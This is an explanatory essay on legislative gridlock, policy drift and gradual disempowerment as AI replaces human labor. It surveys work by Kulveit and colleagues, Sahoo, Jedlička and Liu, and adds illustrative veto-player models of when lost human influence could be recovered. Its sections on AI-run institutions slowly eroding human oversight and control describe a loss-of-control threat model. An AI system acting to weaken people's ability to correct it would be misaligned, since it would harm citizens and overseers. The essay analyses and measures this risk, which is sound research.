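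One of them has already drifted. Americans pay the Social Security tax only on earnings up to a yearly limit, which rises with average wages. Since the early 1980s, the highest salaries have grown faster than the average, so a larger share of the country's pay is now above the limit. The taxable fraction c fell from about 90 percent in 1983 to about 83 percent in recent years, and AI had no part in most of that decline. At the same tax rate and total wages, the lower fraction reduces revenue by nearly 8 percent. Indexing the limit did not prevent this because the formula follows the average wage, and the change was in how wages were distributed.

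AI's effect on the share of income paid as wages is a projection. The American labor share has been falling since around 2000, long before companies could use language models, so a further decline would not by itself be evidence that AI was replacing workers. AI might also raise the pay of people whose work it makes more productive. To see how a large fall would affect tax revenue, suppose a country's income is 100, wages are 60 of that, and a 15 percent tax on all wages raises 9. If the wage share drops to 50 percent and total income stays the same, the tax raises 7.5, a loss of one-sixth. Income would have to grow by 20 percent to bring the revenue back to 9.

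Growth on that scale is possible if AI is productive enough to displace so many workers. Taxes on profits would also bring in more revenue. If the state collects 10 percent of the extra profits in this example, it recovers 1 of the lost 1.5. But that money goes into the general budget, so a social insurance program with its own fund would still be short unless the legislature voted to transfer the money.

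Spending would adjust only partly. American retirees' benefits follow prices once they begin, so a fall in wages does not reduce them. New retirees' benefits depend on average wages, which may not fall when total wages do, because the average covers only people who still have jobs. If AI reduced the number of workers but left the pay of the rest unchanged, the program would lose revenue while its spending on benefits fell little at first.

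Congress would then have to act, as it did in 1977 on the faulty benefit formula of 1972, but the choice would be harder. In 1977 it could solve much of the problem by correcting the formula. To replace lost wage taxes, it would have to raise rates on the remaining workers, cut benefits or tax the owners of capital, and some group would have good reason to block each of these.

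## Would gridlocked institutions keep control as AI advances?

If Congress could not agree on how to replace lost wage-tax revenue, it would still have all its constitutional powers and could raise tax rates whenever it had the votes. Whether it would still be in control depends on whether "control" means authority over the rules, influence over outcomes, or the ability to recover influence after losing it.

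Congress has complete legal authority over the federal minimum wage but little influence over what low-paid workers earn, because states and employers now set almost all of those wages above the federal minimum of $7.25. Congress could regain much of its influence with one new law, since courts, inspectors and employers would all treat a higher minimum as binding.

Under policy drift, institutions keep their authority but lose influence, and the dispute over AI is mostly about whether lost control could be recovered. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat a loss of control as permanent when people have no realistic way to reverse it, even if they are alive and prosperous. By this test, people who hand decisions to AI have not permanently lost control if they can still overrule the system, replace it, or change the institutions that rely on it. Sienicki and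 Sienicki also caution against inferring too much from a widening gap between what AI can do and what institutions can restrain. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, and a safeguard may be stronger than it currently needs to be.

### The argument for quiet loss

The argument that gridlocked institutions would lose control without any formal decision has four premises.

1. AI quickly changes the conditions on which existing laws depend.
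2. Vetoes delay the updating of those laws.
3. Some of the people who gain from the change hold a veto, or can influence someone who does, and they use it.
4. The change weakens the people who would otherwise demand a correction.

If all four are true, outcomes move away from what most people want while the means of correcting them shrink, even if nobody repeals a law or plans the result.

Research on drift supports the premises about delay and blocking well. Filibusters stopped labor bills that had majorities in both houses, and large employers defended the health clause in the 1974 pension law for decades. The research partly supports the premise that losers grow weaker. Unions lost members as labor law aged, and felony voting bans took the vote from more people as imprisonment grew. But these losers were particular groups, and other groups could still act on their behalf. The argument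 about AI adds the claim that a single change could weaken nearly everyone who works for a living at about the same time.

The speed is also new, because most of the drift political scientists have studied took decades. A separate literature covers the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than law can respond. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) discusses the pacing problem together with the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about it in 1980. The dilemma is that a new technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects, and by the time they are visible, it is too deeply embedded to change easily.

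The pacing problem differs from drift because it can occur even if nobody benefits from the delay. A legislature whose members agreed about everything could still act late. In the earlier model of delay, the pacing problem concerns only how far conditions move before a new law takes effect, while drift also involves a pivot who would rather wait.

Experts tend to think that governments will fall behind AI. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-round survey of 29 European specialists in AI policy, carried out in 2024. In the first round, 81 percent thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. One respondent objected that this was "an old argument and not universally true", since a law can set out what society expects and leave technologies to adapt to it. The respondents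 were mostly academics, think tank staff and officials, with hardly anyone from industry, and the survey records their opinions rather than measuring how late governments have been.

### How firms and states could come to need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of why the losers might weaken. Its hypothesis is that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. The argument starts from two ways in which people keep large institutions working roughly in their interest. They act deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies and governments cannot function without their labor and judgment. Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate this second kind of influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

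In the economy, the mechanism is competition. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night, while a human expert takes years to train. If AI also makes better and faster decisions, a company that insists on human approval at every step will lose business to one that doesn't. Managers therefore automate even though they don't want to disempower anyone. As they do, workers receive less of the economy's income, so they have less to spend, and striking gives them less leverage. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, so a large fall in pay would also change what is profitable to produce.

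People might still live well on dividends or government payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people are richer than before but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become hard to afford.

Governments need people in at least three ways. They need taxpayers, so they have a reason to keep the population educated, healthy and employed. They need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. They also need officials and judges, who apply the law with some discretion. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI to police and to administer its laws would risk less by neglecting its citizens. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, can already be less responsive to the public because they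 depend less on taxing it.

Under this hypothesis, elections would continue and politicians would still formally make the decisions. But they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them, and what existing law meant. The right to vote would then drift, much as a fixed payment loses value with inflation, because voters would no longer have the leverage that their labor and taxes give them.

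The obvious remedies may weaken people in another way. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people regain purchasing power but depend for their living on a state that no longer relies on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from one institution to another. A country that limits AI to preserve its citizens' influence may also fall behind rival countries that don't, leaving the most power with states whose people have the least say.

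Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical comparison, and they do not measure whether AI has made any government less responsive. Their comparison with oil states also has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it. This is only partly reassuring, because Norway still taxes its people and relies on them to staff its army, courts and offices.

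Research on individual users comes closer to measurement, but it studies a different kind of disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines patterns of disempowerment in how people actually use AI models, and describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural. It suggests one possible link between the two. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with other people who work with AI assistants. If those teams win business while producing work that departs from human values, the departure could spread through important parts of the economy without AI replacing anyone outright.

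### Urgent matters and long-term capacity

A government could also lose the ability to correct its course through neglect. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines a government that already uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people do. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises while neglecting slower, larger risks.

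In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select information that attracts attention make short-lived, emotional issues look more important than they are. Agencies spend their reserves on these issues and move their analysts to emergency work. Specialists in long-term risks leave because their work keeps being interrupted. Once enough of them have gone, no agency has a good reason to rebuild the expertise, because doing so would take money from the current crisis and AI advice is cheaper. Officials then rely even more on systems whose goals reflect the values of the year they were set. People still vote and legislatures still pass budgets, but the important choices happen earlier, inside systems that few people understand.

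Sahoo supports this account with a simulation in which human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest AI decisions. Those dates come from equations that Sahoo chose, not from data on any government. The simulation shows that the account can be internally consistent, but it gives little guidance on whether or when what it describes would happen.

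Sahoo's main remedy is to give long-term institutions constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority can change. This would stop governments from diverting the money during a crisis. It would also give a minority a veto over changes, and a budget fixed as a sum of money would lose value to inflation unless it was indexed.

### Why a correction might come

The argument that gridlocked institutions would quietly lose control depends on AI continuing to harm some veto holders but not others, and this is the strongest reason to doubt it. When a change hurts everyone with a veto, models of policy decay predict new legislation. American health reform and the European Union's quick ban on nonconsensual sexual images made with AI both fit this prediction. If AI causes sudden damage that reaches legislators, donors and companies along with everyone else, gridlock may not last long.

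People who lose from AI can also organize before the damage is complete. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes two gradual scenarios for leaving this out. One is *Gradual Disempowerment*. In the other, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička argues that both describe many feedback loops, but only ones that make matters worse, and that they present the public as onlookers and include little about movements, countermovements and open conflict.

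Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won limits on its use. Jedlička adds that the workers whom AI threatens now include many skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize than the Luddites did. People also tend to resist when they feel something is taking away a freedom they value. Because their institutions differ, the United States, the European Union and China are likely to follow different paths, so a loss of influence in one would not necessarily mean a loss everywhere.

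Jedlička's most original claim is that fear of advanced AI can change politics before the technology arrives, and that this reaction may redirect or stop its development. Jedlička calls such a political break a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms the world. A prediction that people will lose control could therefore help prevent that loss by prompting them to act.

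The criticism is persuasive against forecasts of a smooth, uniform decline, but less so against the claim that correction may fail. The Luddites' resistance did not last, and Parliament made breaking textile machines punishable by death. The Hollywood strike worked because studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of leverage. They also consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that economic, cultural and political pressures could reinforce one another faster than people can resist them. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, that past escapes from technological traps do not guarantee another, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before an eruption. The disagreement is largely about whether people will mobilize while they still have leverage.

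While the federal legislature is gridlocked, states can pass their own laws where federal law leaves them room, and agencies can use the discretion they already have. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) write in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of ways to make AI systems follow the law, that law has relatively robust methods of adapting old rules to new economic and technological conditions. If developers succeeded in building AI systems that follow the law, a new law could affect millions of automated decisions as soon as it took effect. But a system that faithfully followed an outdated statute would also reproduce its outdated effects.

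Vetoes also protect people, because a president who wanted to postpone elections, or a company that wanted immunity for harm its AI causes, would need the consent of the same veto players who slow down ordinary reform. A government with a single veto player could correct a drifting law in a week, but it could give away its own powers just as quickly. Vetoes therefore help people keep the authority over the rules that they would need to recover lost influence later. They protect much less against losses of influence that require no new law, such as when a company automates its accounts department or a ministry buys software to draft its regulations.

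### When waiting is the safer choice

A slow legislature may also avoid mistakes. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025), an essay for Lawfare, argues that the pacing problem is a reason for restraint, because legislators who hurry to regulate a technology they do not understand will get the details wrong, and the errors will outlast the technology. Once a statute is in force, companies build their businesses around it and some acquire an interest in keeping it.

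One of their examples is California's flammability rule for furniture fabric. Manufacturers did not want to make separate products for one large state, so the rule effectively became a national standard and spread potentially toxic flame retardants across the country. They also object to fixed compute thresholds and point out that a requirement to submit audits achieves little if nobody in government can evaluate them.

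Besides sunset clauses, they recommend retrospective reviews and sunrise clauses, which keep a law from taking effect until stated conditions are met, such as having a trained agency or a reliable test. The European Union did something similar when it postponed duties for high-risk AI because the technical standards were not ready. But Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will write such laws, since voters reward visible action more than patience. They would rather rely on courts and general law, a position Dickinson later developed in *Law Proofing the Future*.

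Vetoes and organized beneficiaries make these statutes "sticky" and also cause drift, because they keep bad new laws in place and prevent old ones from being updated. The argument is therefore as much a reason to make laws easier to revise as to pass fewer of them. Whether to wait depends on whether people will keep their ability to recover. They can learn first and legislate later if they will have as much influence in ten years as they have now. But if the delay itself reduces their influence, then by the time they understand the problem well, they may no longer be able to do much about it.

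### Could AI speed up lawmaking?

AI might shorten the delay as well as increase the pace of change. The best-documented trial was in San Francisco, where the city's code and resolutions contain about 16 million words and nobody had a complete list of what they required. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes STARA, a search tool built at Stanford University. It divides a legal code into separate provisions, attaches the definitions and cross-references each one depends on, and uses a language model to classify the provisions. *What Is the Law?*, the technical paper on the tool, reports that STARA is substantially more accurate than ordinary language models.

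The search tool STARA found 528 reports that San Francisco's laws required officials to write, including one every two years on newspaper racks that the city has since removed. In a separate search, it found all 111 of the city's known commissions and 33 more. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, said his office would probably never have attempted the project without the tool. In the 1980s, the US Justice Department spent two years trying to count federal crimes by hand and gave up.

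City lawyers then asked each department which reports it still needed. By June 2025 they had a 351-page ordinance that would delete or merge 36 percent of the reports the city could change. It took another 13 months to pass. In June 2026 the supervisors, the city's legislators, balked at the size of the rewrite, even though many of the reports were plainly obsolete (Mission Local, 2026). The ordinance, which had grown to 362 pages, passed in July by 7 votes to 4, over objections that it was too broad for a single vote and that it changed reporting on surveillance (Mission Local, 2026).

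The newspaper racks are a case of policy decay, since nobody gained from the old requirement. The ordinance would presumably have passed sooner if it had contained only such items, but the dispute was about reports that somebody valued. San Francisco Public Press describes residents who met to imagine the city in 2046 and discussed, among other things, what to do with old fire hydrants. Days later, the city decided that inspectors would update the public on firefighting equipment less often. An official may see such a report as a burden while a resident sees it as a way to check on the government, and STARA could not settle that disagreement by finding the requirement.

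Searching and drafting are still constraints in some places. SIEPR's *How AI is helping states cut through decades of red tape* reports that the Stanford team had scanned 500 million words of law from all 50 states by July 2026. The team found that California officials may never have completed 30 percent of the recurring reports the state requires. New York's governor used the work in an executive order telling agencies to review outdated rules. An executive order needs only the governor's consent, so a better search tool can make a larger difference to it than to legislation in a divided legislature.

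Passing a law is also only part of updating a policy. *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) describes how flexible laws become rigid as they pass down through a bureaucracy. A federal law on computer security, for example, lists about 300 protective measures, from which teams should choose the relevant ones. In practice, officials at several levels must approve each new piece of software, and any of them can refuse. None wants to be blamed for letting a team skip a measure, so teams often have to implement all 300, which leaves less time to test whether the software is secure.

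These officials are veto players, though no constitution lists them as such. Pahlka cites an average of four years for federal agencies to make a rule through public notice and comment. At the rate described earlier, the largest AI training run would grow about 400-fold in that time. She recommends hiring capable people and letting them use their judgment, because new mandates would pass down the same chain. European experts had a similar priority when Ojanen and colleagues asked them what would keep the AI Act current. They ranked resources for enforcement highest, followed by the power to amend the law through secondary measures.

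Suppose a legislature needs 6 months to find a problem and draft a bill, 12 months to bargain over it and 6 months to put it into force. If AI reduces the first stage to almost nothing, the total falls from 24 months to about 18. But if AI also makes conditions change twice as fast, they change as much in those 18 months as they used to in 36. If a pivot gains from the old law and refuses to bargain, faster drafting makes no difference.

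AI could help more where legislators hesitate because they do not know what a new law will do. A better forecast might persuade a cautious pivot, like the one in the earlier example, to accept a larger correction, but it would not persuade a pivot who already understands a law's effects and likes them.

### An outage and a slow shift in income

The models of gridlock predict different results for a visible accident and for a gradual change in who has money and bargaining power. Suppose drift has already moved the outcome to 0.6 in the earlier legislature, which has ideal points at −1, 0 and 1 and squared losses.

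Now an AI system that banks, hospitals and power companies depend on fails for several days. Everyone blames the system and expects more failures under the existing law, and these expected failures add 1 to each legislator's loss from keeping it. The right pivot's loss would be 0.4² + 1 = 1.16 under that law, but only 1 under a new law that prevents further failures and returns the outcome to 0, so she accepts the new law. If the median legislator writes the bill, the outage therefore leads to safer systems and reverses the earlier drift.

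The result is very different if the right pivot writes the bill. The left pivot's loss under the existing law is 1.6² + 1 = 3.56, so she will accept a repair with an outcome as far right as about 0.89. The legislature acts just as quickly, but the outcome is further from the median than before the accident. A shared emergency therefore makes a new law likely, but whom it favors depends on who writes it. The prediction of quick action also depends on legislators agreeing about the cause. If the company can plausibly blame the failure on something else, legislators will expect less benefit from a repair and concede less to get it.

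For the slow change, suppose AI moves income and bargaining power from workers to owners, so that the outcome starts at 0 and shifts 0.1 to the right each year. As in the earlier case of gradual drift, no corrective bill passes until the outcome reaches 1, after ten years, and later bills only keep it near 1. A large enough shock at any time would still bring it back to 0. The legislature loses influence over the outcome but can always recover it, because the assumption that veto players are fixed rules out permanent loss.

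One way to relax it is to let the outcome affect who sits in the legislature. Suppose that each unit of movement in the outcome x shifts every legislator's ideal by f units in the same direction. If owners use their gains to elect allies while unions lose members, f is positive. If workers respond by voting for candidates who promise to reverse the change, f is negative. The right pivot's ideal is now 1 + fx, so she first becomes willing to act when

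x = 1 / (1 − f),

and by then the median's ideal has moved from 0 to f / (1 − f).

| Feedback f | Outcome at which the right pivot will act | Years of drift before then | Median's ideal by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 7 | −0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 50 | 4 |
| 1 or more | never | no limit | keeps moving |

When f is −0.5, the losers' response brings agreement three years sooner, and the new median would like to move the outcome back past its starting point. When f is 0.5, the legislature waits twice as long, and even a full correction returns the outcome only to 1, where the right pivot originally wanted it. When f is 1 or more, the right pivot's ideal stays ahead of the outcome, so drift alone never produces a correction.

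This extension is illustrative and its numbers have no empirical basis, but it helps show where views on gradual disempowerment differ. Kulveit and colleagues in effect expect f to be positive and to grow as employers and governments need people less. Jedlička expects it to be negative in at least some countries and periods. Past cases support both views. Aging labor law weakened the unions that wanted to replace it, while the decline of private health insurance eventually created new supporters of reform. The value of f could also change over time. If it is negative while workers can still strike but turns positive after AI has taken over much of their work, as it might, an early correction would be far easier than a late one.

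Legislators' ideals can shift without a loss of control. If voters come to like the new distribution of income, a legislature that leaves it alone is doing what they want. The shift is worrying if voters' own views haven't changed, or if they changed because somebody manipulated them.

New veto players may appear as well. A government that runs its tax office, hospitals and army on systems from two or three companies may be unable to regulate those companies without their cooperation. The companies would then have something close to a veto, though not a constitutional one. Foreign rivals could have a similar effect if legislators believed that any restriction would put their country at a disadvantage. A single election can also remove a veto player, but the model assumes steady feedback and leaves out such abrupt changes.

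### Measuring the lag

Liu proposes a way to measure how far governments lag behind embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The method, which would also suit other kinds of AI, divides the delay into three parts.

| Lag | When the clock starts | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Companies begin using a system | Reliable data show where it is in use and how it changes work |
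| Institutional | Officials verify a problem | They impose an enforceable duty, open a formal review or provide funded help |
| Distributive | Wages, hours or regional employment measurably fall | Support reaches the people affected |

Speeches and preliminary consultations do not stop the institutional clock. Liu would also record what share of deployments the data cover, because a government could respond promptly to the few deployments it sees and miss the rest. For the European Union's compute threshold, the clock had run for at least ten months by late July 2026, counting from the planned briefing of national governments in September 2025.

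Ordinary job statistics are a poor guide to observational lag. Suppose a warehouse brings in robots to move goods while its employees continue to pick and pack them. The employees keep their job titles, and unemployment doesn't rise. But the company needs fewer hours of human work and controls the pace of work more closely. Liu therefore wants large employers to report which tasks their machines perform and how workers' hours change.

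Those reports could trigger action automatically. In Liu's example, officials would begin a review if the machines' operating hours rose by more than 20 percent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10 percent. The thresholds are only illustrations. Such a trigger would extend indexation beyond sums of money, since a published figure would start the response without a new vote. As with indexation, a trigger tied to the wrong figure would repeatedly start the wrong response. Companies might also change how they record hours to avoid setting it off.

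Liu's measures show how quickly governments respond but reveal little about whose wishes they follow. To assess that, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces. They would also test how well ordinary democratic methods still influence outcomes. Some of these figures would be ambiguous. A company may use AI for most of its decisions and still follow its owners' wishes closely, and a complex law may be hard for citizens to read for reasons unrelated to AI.

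The ability to recover influence is the hardest to measure because it shows only when people try to use it. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question the point beyond which human influence is critically weakened. Researchers could start with smaller tests, such as how often a policy changes after a lasting majority of voters turns against it, or whether an agency can still do its work with an AI system switched off for a week. Repeating these tests over several years would show whether recovery was getting harder.

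Better measurement also faces a political obstacle. Liu's reporting duty would need a law in most countries, and the companies with the most to report may have reason to oppose it.
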